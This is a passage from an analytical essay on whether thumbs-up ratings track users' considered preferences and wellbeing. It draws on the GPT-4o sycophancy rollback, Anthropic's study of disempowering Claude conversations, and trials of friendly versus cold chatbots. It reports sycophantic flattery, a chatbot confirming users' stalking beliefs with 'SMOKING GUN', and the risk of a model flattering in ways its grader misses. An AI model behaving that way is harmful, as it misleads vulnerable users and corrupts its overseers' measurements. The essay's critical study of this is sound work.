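User feedback also exposed the fault. The update had passed OpenAI's formal checks, but the company reversed it within three days of completing the release, after a weekend of monitoring that included user feedback. Many users objected to the flattery, so the incident is weak evidence that users simply like it.

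One explanation is that the ratings and the complaints came from different people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe those who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, and there is no figure for how many of the 500 million users agreed with them. Another is that a thumbs up rates only one answer, while a complaint can be about how ChatGPT behaves in general. A user may enjoy being called a genius once, then see on social media that ChatGPT has said the same to many other users. Her thumbs up and her later complaint could both be sincere, but the complaint is probably closer to her considered preference because she knew more when she made it.

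However, complaints are more likely to expose obvious flattery than subtle flattery. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the incident that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI restored it anyway to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. People had used GG for about a month before HH appeared, and their complaints had not led OpenAI to withdraw it.

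Some of the people most affected had no complaints. In March, Altman and other executives received emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and the cases by themselves don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises. Still, they show why a company can't rely on users to report this kind of harm. A person who believes an AI has revealed a great truth is unlikely to press thumbs down.

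### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In early August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. This time the people who protested wanted the more agreeable model. In one widely shared Reddit post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI withdrew it again, as Willison recorded.

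On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure counts all users, it understates demand, since the restored model was available only to paying users. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", citing the promise of notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own imitations. The campaign was still active in October 2026. That month, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported a new proposal for OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026).

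*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the campaign's hashtag over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said the writer depended on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write such posts partly to persuade, so the percentages describe the campaign better than they describe GPT-4o's users.

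In some ways, these people's wishes come much closer to considered preferences than ratings do. The protesters had used GPT-4o for months and could compare it with its replacement, whereas an annotator compares two answers within minutes. Many gave reasons, and some have held the same view for more than a year. Someone who finds GPT-4o better for creative work may be right about which tool suits her.

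*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the movement as a grief reaction rather than a rational assessment of what users had lost. It bases this on research about people who lost AI companions, not on a study of how the protesters reasoned. Even if users were grieving, they could still have been right about the value of what they lost, because people also grieve for things they have good reason to value.

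The harder problem is that GPT-4o helped create the wish to keep it. If the woman grew attached to it because it always took her side against her sister, her wish may last as long as the attachment does, so its persistence proves little. A better test would be to show her how the model answered when her sister described the same quarrel, and to ask her again after she had used another model for several months. Some people would probably still want GPT-4o, and their wish could reasonably be called a considered one. Public posts can't show how many people would.

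Altman made a similar distinction in a post that August, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). He did not object to heavy use by people who were making progress towards their own goals. He worried about users who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". He also mentioned people who want to use ChatGPT less and feel that they can't. A company that counts daily visits would record their frequent use as success, even though this revealed preference conflicts with what they want on reflection.

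Many protesters also objected to losing the choice of model, regardless of how good the model was. One compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" A person can believe, after careful thought, that users should pick their own model, even if she would give up her attachment to this one after thinking about it just as carefully.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

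After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction.

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and added the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Such a signal can outweigh the thumbs signal without replacing it. In the hypothetical example, the new signal might score the flattering answer 1.0 below the frank one and have 20% of the weight, with 40% each for the primary and thumbs signals. The frank answer would then win by 0.08.

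On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users. OpenAI had not used A/B tests to measure sycophancy in April.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the measure and also trained the model on a sycophancy score. A model can lower such a score by flattering less or by flattering in ways that the grader misses. An expert quoted by Goldman (2025) had warned after the rollback that a developer might only teach a model to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious". Outside tests give some reassurance. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still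 missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a further update in October 2025, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The system card's section on sycophancy has no results on long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. According to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after complaints that it was too formal. The company reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

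Later models are still sycophantic under pressure. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight recent models over five messages in each of 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the scenarios, the second-lowest rate, and the highest was 64.4%. Nearly all the failures the grader cited came after the model's first reply, so rating only that reply would miss them. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so the results don't show how far OpenAI's models have improved since 2025.

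Their experiment also shows that correcting sycophancy too bluntly can make a model colder. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate to 3.1%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios about acknowledging what users feel and respecting their choices, its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third instruction, which asked for both firmness and warmth, reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder. The researchers had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

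## Thumbs up for harmful conversations: Anthropic's study of Claude users

OpenAI partly blamed thumbs ratings for the GPT-4o update, but it has not published which conversations users gave a thumbs up. In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with these signs more often than to conversations in general.

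### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The definition does not depend on how much freedom or money the person has, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values counts as empowered.

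An AI could distort the thinking of the woman whose sister mocked her in each of these ways:

- **Reality distortion:** She asks why her sister did it, and the AI states as fact that her sister envies her. She believes it, and it is false.
- **Value judgment distortion:** She asks whether she would be a bad person if she broke off contact. The AI replies that she owes her sister nothing, and she adopts that verdict although family loyalty matters a great deal to her.
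- **Action distortion:** She asks the AI to write a message ending contact and sends it word for word, although it doesn't express what she wanted to tell her sister.

A transcript rarely shows whether any of this has happened, because it doesn't contain the woman's deeper values or the rest of her life. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measure disempowerment *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that make distortion possible. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether a patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest.

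For value judgments and actions, the potential for distortion consists largely of delegation. If the woman keeps asking what to write to her sister and accepts each draft, the conversation has potential for action distortion even if every draft says what she would have wanted to say. Under the study's rules, an AI that only supports a moral judgment the woman has already made does not create potential for value judgment distortion, but it does if it adds its own confident verdicts about her sister.

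### How common the conversations were

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as routine coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe potential was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 with severe potential. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

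A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, Anthropic's summary on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the rate of false alarms could exceed the low rates of severe conversations in the study. The study's checks can't rule that out. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of the 350 judgments and came within one level in 96%. But 50 conversations, selected to include many severe ones, cannot reveal an error that occurs once in 2,000 ordinary ones. At that rate, the full sample would contain about 750 false alarms, compared with roughly 1,140 conversations graded severe for beliefs. The study's first filter also made the opposite mistake, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus graded moderate or severe in a separate test.

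The exact rates therefore deserve little weight, but some of the severe cases are hard to dismiss. In one group of conversations, users described being stalked or watched by relatives, colleagues or intelligence services, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

Moderate cases can look much more ordinary. In one example from the grading instructions, a user asks, over ten messages, whether to apply for a job, what to put in the cover letter and what to wear to the interview.

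### What users gave a thumbs up

The ratings come from a different sample, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than others. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of the sample's 563,612 conversations, which date from October 2024 to November 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations that had moderate or severe potential, and of those with signs that a distortion had actually happened.

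| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgment | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The middle column probably describes mostly moderate cases. In the December sample, severe conversations made up about 16% of the moderate-or-severe group for beliefs, 9% for value judgments and 2% for actions. If the rated sample had a similar mix, the high ratings for potential action distortion came overwhelmingly from people like the job applicant.

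Sharma and colleagues checked different subject areas and found a consistent pattern. This makes it less likely that the ratings differ only because users rate personal conversations higher than coding sessions, where they can see that a program doesn't run.

They don't describe a similar check by month, and timing could explain part of the gap. The share of thumbs up rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. If such conversations were twice as common from April 2025 onwards as before, and users rated them like all others in the same month, their share of thumbs up would still be about one percentage point above the baseline, because more of them would come from months when ratings were high.

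A more serious problem is that the grading depends partly on how the user reacts. Under the instructions, pushback counts as a sign that the user is thinking independently, which lowers the grade, and acceptance counts as a sign of distortion. Suppose an AI tells two women that their sisters are envious. One asks how the AI could know that and clicks thumbs down. The other writes "you're so right" and clicks thumbs up. The second conversation is more likely to count as distorting, so the measure selects for satisfied users to some extent. The high ratings show that people who accepted such answers did not secretly resent them, but they are weaker evidence about how people in general react.

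The ratings are also imprecise. A user rates one answer, but the classifier assesses the whole conversation up to that point, so the distortion may have occurred fifty messages before the answer she liked. The same user may also appear more than once. For its later study of personal guidance, Anthropic filtered a million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. Sharma and colleagues describe no such step for the ratings, so a few people who rate often could have extra influence.

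*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving conversational models already in public use, describes how thumbs ratings can mislead. Users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question but a thumbs up to the concrete answer that followed. They also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to predict thumbs therefore favoured long answers over questions. This matters in the woman's case because asking what she wants from her sister is one of the main ways an AI can avoid deciding for her. The developers stopped using thumbs predictions as a direct training target and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking answers.

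Above all, these users had no alternative to compare, so the study doesn't show that they preferred conversations with disempowerment potential to something better. A woman who gives a thumbs up to a ready-made message might have been just as pleased with an answer that helped her write her own. The study does show that such conversations can earn high ratings, so a developer can't rely on thumbs down to find them.

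### Why regret appears for actions but not for false beliefs

The split in the table's last column comes largely from the study's definitions. The classifier counted an action distortion as having happened only if there was evidence that the user had acted because of Claude *and* that they regretted it or felt it did not reflect their own judgment. For value judgments, the user had to adopt a view from Claude and later disown it. Users who express this kind of regret, for example by saying "you made me do stupid things", are unlikely to click thumbs up.

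Suppose 1,000 women send their sisters a message that Claude wrote, and 900 are glad they did while 100 regret it. Only the 100 enter the category, so its low ratings don't show how the other 900 would rate their conversations. Anthropic's summary that users tend to rate these conversations poorly once they appear to have acted on them is therefore too broad, because the low ratings come only from users who acted and regretted it.

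The classifier counted a false belief when the user said they had become convinced of something untrue, or acted on it, even if they expressed no regret. Its instructions list thanks for "opening my eyes" as evidence, so gratitude helps define this category, as regret helps define the others.

Another reason, separate from the definitions, is that people can't recognise a belief as false while they still hold it, though they can regret a message they know they sent. If the woman believes that her sister envies her, an AI that confirms it seems perceptive. Her sister may reply to a cruel message within minutes, but nothing may ever correct the belief about envy, and the woman may read her sister's later coldness as further proof. Sharma and colleagues found that most users whose false beliefs they identified kept them, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships.

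Other chatbots also strengthen such beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. The logs came from people caught in delusional spirals, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. But it fits the pattern in which a user seeks confirmation, gets it, and builds on it.

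The result for value judgments is the weakest of the three. Sharma and colleagues found no signs of actual distortion of this kind in the 1.5 million December conversations, and when they developed the classifier they could not find a genuine example to test it on. Such signs were also rare for the other two kinds, at about 1 in 2,100 conversations for beliefs and 1 in 5,600 for actions. These rates are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to go back and tell the AI.

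Regret is still valuable evidence because it is one of the few signals in this data that can reflect a conversation's consequences. If the woman returns and gives the conversation a thumbs down after her sister has blocked her, that rating is closer to a considered preference than the thumbs up she might have given when she first read the draft.

But people also regret good decisions that turn out badly. The grading rules accept "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" as sufficient evidence of action distortion, yet an apology can backfire even if the woman was right to make it. "It wasn't me", another phrase from these conversations, is stronger evidence that the message conflicted with her values, because it is about the message itself and not only how it was received. Relying on regret also favours cautious advice, because a message that ends in a quarrel gives her something specific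 to regret, while a woman whom the AI persuaded to stay silent may never learn that her sister was waiting to hear from her.

### Does the reward model favour such answers?

High ratings affect future answers only if training rewards whatever earned them. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They did it in five steps:

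1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a distorting answer, such as a request to be told what to do.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each one ten times under instructions to validate users and give them firm orders. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often led to disempowering answers.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of the 360.
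4. Opus 4.5 judged whether each of these 11,520 answers supported disempowerment.
5. The reward model scored the answers, and the researchers used the scores for best-of-N selection.

Best-of-N selection draws N answers from Sonnet to the same message and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With N = 1, the result is what Sonnet tends to write. As N grows, the selected answers increasingly reflect what the reward model scores highly. The method imitates how training pushes an assistant toward higher-scoring answers, without changing the assistant.

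Suppose that a share p of the answers to a message is disempowering. The chance that the winning answer is disempowering depends on how the selector treats that property:

- always picks a disempowering answer if there is one: 1 − (1 − p)^N
- always avoids one if it can: p^N
- gives scores unrelated to the property: p

If 40% of possible answers are disempowering and a selector chooses from eight, a selector that always prefers disempowering answers will choose one 98% of the time. One that always avoids them will do so less than 0.1% of the time, and an indifferent one 40% of the time. Only the indifferent selector's rate stays the same as the number of answers grows. Sharma and colleagues plotted the first two selectors for comparison, and the curve for Anthropic's reward model stayed close to flat between them. On average, then, the reward model neither rewarded disempowering answers much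 nor discouraged them.

The test could have detected a fairly small preference. If scores are roughly normally distributed and disempowering answers score a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average, picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers would raise the disempowering share from 40% to about 50%. With 360 messages, chance would typically move that share by only two or three percentage points.

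That calculation assumes Opus judged the answers correctly, but Sharma and colleagues report that its verdicts were noisy. It sometimes gave different verdicts to answers with no apparent difference, and sometimes to identical advice because one version added "but you know best". Random verdicts would flatten the curve for any reward model. The two comparison curves would still look steep because the answers behind them were chosen using the same verdicts, so their steepness doesn't show that the verdicts were sound.

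A flat average can also hide strong preferences in opposite directions. In one published example, a user with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the AI to decide what to do. An answer that ordered the user to stop and eat scored 0.84, while one that gave nearly the same advice but left the decision to the user scored −0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicted that about 73% of raters would prefer the first answer. For the average to stay flat, the model must have scored the less disempowering answer higher in other cases.

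The flat curve suggests that this reward model's scores did not simply mirror users' preferences, since users' thumbs ratings had seemed to favour disempowerment. Training on its scores would probably leave the overall rate of disempowering answers to such messages about the same. That is better than raising it, but a developer who wants to lower it needs another signal. The messages were artificial and selected to be difficult, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

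### When it is reasonable to defer

It is hard to see how the order to eat harmed the hungry user, who had written "just decide for me i cant think straight rn". Someone in that state has good reason to let another person, or an AI, decide about lunch. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their findings "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer". They add that deference is not a problem in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them.

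On this reading, a thumbs up may reflect a sensible judgment that the AI was better placed to decide. Deferring makes most sense when the adviser is more likely than the person to be right and the person keeps control of the goal. The woman could reasonably let an AI word a message once she has decided what to say, and read it before she sends it. She has less reason to let it decide whether to forgive her sister, because it has heard only one side and no expertise settles how much family loyalty should count in her life.

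People seem to draw such distinctions themselves. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions. Their answers depended on trust, financial benefit and whether they valued taking part in the activity. A thumbs up doesn't show whether the woman was glad to hand over the wording, the decision or both.

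Good advice can still leave her worse off if she stops making such decisions herself. The LessWrong reader who worried about false alarms also asked how to score advice that is sound but "subtly erodes independent decision-making habits". Sharma and colleagues reply in part that losing a skill is not always disempowering. People who use GPS instead of navigating by the stars have lost nothing they need to live by their values. But they presumably do need to be able to work out what to do about their own sister, and a study of single conversations can't detect the loss of that skill. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) argues that researchers should find out where "consultation hardens into deference" instead of assuming that it does.

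Sharma and colleagues use a person's authentic values to separate harmless deference from disempowerment, which avoids making Anthropic the judge of how people should live. But the classifier has no access to those values, so it often relies on whether the AI handed the decision back to the user.

That substitute favours people who value deciding for themselves. Suppose the woman sincerely believes that she should follow her mother's wishes in family disputes. If she asks what to do and the AI replies "What feels right to you?", it may nudge her toward a more individualistic view than her own. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, this could disempower her, yet the grader in the reward model test would treat the reply as resisting distortion. A value that came from a conversation can still be authentic, since people often learn from advice. Deciding which changes a person would truly endorse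 requires an account of authentic or informed desire. Sharma and colleagues also write that immediate safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis.

An experiment could help distinguish reasonable deference from a preference that people later disown. Researchers could take users who ask an AI to decide for them, randomly give some a direct answer and others help with deciding, and ask for ratings immediately and some weeks later. If deferring was reasonable, people who received direct answers should still be happy with them once they know how things turned out. They should also be happier with direct answers to questions like what to have for lunch than to questions like whether to forgive a sister.

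## Month-long trials that measured both ratings and wellbeing

Anthropic knows which conversations with Claude got a thumbs up, but not how those users were doing a month later. A few research teams have collected both kinds of information. They randomly assign people to different versions of an AI, ask them to rate it along the way, and give them questionnaires about mood, anxiety and loneliness before and after. These trials are the most direct evidence on whether ratings track wellbeing, because the same people provide both measures. Random assignment also means the trials can show whether differences between the versions cause changes in ratings and wellbeing.

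### Four weeks with a friendly or a cold AI

The most detailed trial comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Everyone used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but some got a version that behaved like a friend and others a more detached one.

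The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. This shifts the model's behaviour in one direction without any written instruction. They multiplied the list by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 made the model cold and formal and 1 made it as friendly as the trial allowed.

At the friendly end, the AI joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed personal interest in the user. People also gave higher ratings to this relationship-seeking behaviour in PRISM-X. The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones, and all of these differences are causal. The emotional health measure combines short standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health measure combines questions about loneliness and about friends and relatives.

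| Measure | When people answered | Friendly AI minus cold AI |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | After each conversation | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | After each conversation | +0.2, not significant |
| Positive mood | After each conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | Weekly | +10.3 |
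| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | Weekly | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future (0–100) | At the end | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | At the end | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | At the end | +0.04, not significant |

The ratings for engagement and likeability favored the friendly AI, but the health questionnaires gave no reason to choose either AI. The result for emotional health is fairly precise. The data are hard to reconcile with an average difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, and a difference of 0.05 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

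Engagement and attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of 0.5 and were lower at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about 0.28, more than halfway from neutral to the 0.5 peak. In separate tests, the steering vector also raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so people who liked the friendly AI may have been responding partly to flattery.

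The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about personal matters and half to debate UK policy. Compared with the policy group, people who discussed personal matters liked the AI slightly more (by 2.1 points) but found it less helpful (by 4.3 points), and their emotional health was slightly worse at the end of the month (by 0.06 standard deviations). In both comparisons, only the helpfulness ratings were in line with the health questionnaires.

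Two comparisons are thin evidence that developers could solve the problem by asking "was this helpful?" instead of "did you like it?" A policy debate may also seem more helpful simply because it supplies more facts. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people found the sycophantic AI more helpful, though it did not improve their emotional wellbeing.

The small deficit among people with personal topics may be a missed benefit rather than a harm. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 people, who talked to the AI once and answered the health questionnaires again about a month later. People who debated policy for a month had slightly better emotional health than this group, and people who discussed personal matters had about the same. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison can't establish what caused the difference,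 and it isn't obvious why daily policy debates would make anyone feel better.

### Why first impressions overstate later approval

People rated the friendly AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first conversation and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the friendly AI fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold one rose by 0.19. The friendly AI's effect on mood also faded.

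First ratings partly measure novelty. Users notice warmth and humour within the first minute, before they can know that the jokes and compliments will be much the same the next day. A plain manner appeals less at first, and people may need several days to notice that it suits them. Helpfulness ratings did not show this pattern, and stayed nearly equal for the two kinds of AI all month.

Developers mostly collect ratings at this early stage. Suppose an 11-point lead corresponds to a gap of 0.30 in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a 4-point lead corresponds to about 0.11. If the starting model is friendly half the time and β is 0.1, training on first-day ratings would produce friendly answers 95% of the time at the optimum, compared with 75% for ratings from the twentieth session. Later ratings would still push the model towards friendliness, but less strongly. If the lead had kept shrinking at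 the same rate, it would have disappeared after about a dozen more sessions, but the trial ended too soon to show whether this would happen.

### Wanting an AI more while liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to seek it out or continue it. The two usually occur together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes while getting little pleasure from them. If the same can happen with AI, then the number of people who return each day measures wanting and may not even show that they enjoy the product. That number helped persuade OpenAI to release its April 2025 update.

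Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the daily ratings and wanting mainly with one weekly statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement with this statement, which they call separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions of the AI, and faster with the friendlier ones. People's sense of being understood by the AI fell over the same weeks, also faster with the friendlier versions. In human friendships, the early excitement usually fades too, but the friends come to know each other better.

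The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than it first appears. Separation distress rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI, so the rise may partly have been ordinary regret that something pleasant was ending. More than 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study. At the end, they could stay for a few extra minutes, unpaid, to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. But goodbyes were not significantly more common with the friendly AI than with the cold one.

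Kirk and colleagues also sort participants by whether their liking and wanting went up or down. The two moved together for most people, but in 23% of participants liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers interpret as a signal of dependency forming. That share is lower than would be expected if the two changes were unrelated. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both by chance.

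The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. The pattern was about four percentage points more common with the friendly AI than with the cold one, and about nine points more common among people who discussed personal matters with a friendly AI than among those who debated policy with a cold one. So friendliness probably causes some people to want an AI more as they enjoy it less, though in this trial it did so for a small minority.

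The friendly AI also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no detectable effect a month later. This is experimental evidence that using a warm, agreeable AI helps create the wish for one, a possibility the protests over GPT-4o had raised.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an earlier trial of the same length, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial, which Shi and colleagues later analysed, followed 981 daily ChatGPT users and produced more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly varied the medium (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and the subject (anything, personal matters or impersonal ones). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI, and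 problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control.

In the revised paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. This result replaces several effects that the first version reported in March 2025. The older findings still circulate, for example in an MIT Media Lab summary that links personal conversations to greater loneliness but lower emotional dependence. The trial had about 330 people for each medium and each kind of subject, compared with about 800 on each side of Kirk and colleagues' main comparison, so it was more likely to miss a small effect.

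People who spent longer with ChatGPT did worse on these outcomes, whichever version they had. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not control how long anyone used it. Loneliness could itself lead to longer use, since someone having a lonely month has more time for ChatGPT and more reason to open it.

### Following an AI's personal advice

People might rate an AI's advice as well as its friendliness, and the value of advice depends on what happens when they act on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, using a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Each participant had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers questioned participants again two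 to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, since GPT-4o makes suggestions about those too. People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake, and more than 60% followed advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Both results are causal. The researchers also gave GPT-4o personal details about a random half of those seeking advice. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and led to slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up than impersonal advice did, though wellbeing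 was no higher than in the hobby group.

People who followed the advice also improved more than people who didn't, and the hobby group showed the same pattern. This doesn't show that following the advice caused the improvement, because someone who is ready to make changes may both take advice and feel better for other reasons.

Participants' ratings of the advice on the day, including how concrete, safe and valuable it was, did not predict whether they followed it. Only their stated intention to follow it and how surprising they found it did. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from an AI that had flattered them, but the trial did not vary flattery, so something else may explain the link.

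The trial does not show that the advice was worthless. Nobody in it talked to a friend or a counsellor, and one such conversation might not have raised a wellbeing score three weeks later either. Some good advice also has little effect on wellbeing scores. For example, a 20-minute conversation in which GPT-4o persuaded someone to have a mole checked could have been very valuable without changing their mood. The researchers also blocked any reply that their software flagged as harmful, so the results apply to advice with that extra safeguard.

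### People who use companion apps

Trial participants talk to an AI because researchers pay them to. People who seek out an AI companion may respond differently, but most research on them is observational. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and analysed chat histories donated by 237 of them. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

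Only 11.8% of these users said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, although about half described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who named companionship had lower wellbeing than others who used chatbots as heavily. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people with partners in the same analysis, and it was larger among those who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more. In general, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing. But the intensity questions also covered how proud people felt of using chatbots, which happier people may answer more positively, and the link did not appear among users who donated their chats.

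None of these results is causal. Unhappy people may turn to a companion, and the data can't show whether it then helps or harms them. In a model that controlled for the size of people's social networks but left out intensity, the gap in wellbeing was less than half as large. Stanford HAI's news report, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), overstates the evidence. People with fewer close ties were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but the link between companionship and low wellbeing was no stronger for them than for others.

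*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up survey, comes closer to showing how a harm might arise. It questioned 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users again after about a year. Those who used it more intensely or more as a companion had slightly lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The researchers suggest that AI companions displace human company.

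But the measures of later use, time with people and wellbeing all come from the same second survey, so a lonely year could have caused heavy use as easily as heavy use caused the loneliness. The wellbeing scale also covers people's social lives. In the first survey, three of its six items were about loneliness, social support and belonging, and people who see others less will tend to score lower on those items almost by definition. Nearly two-thirds of the original respondents did not return for the second survey.

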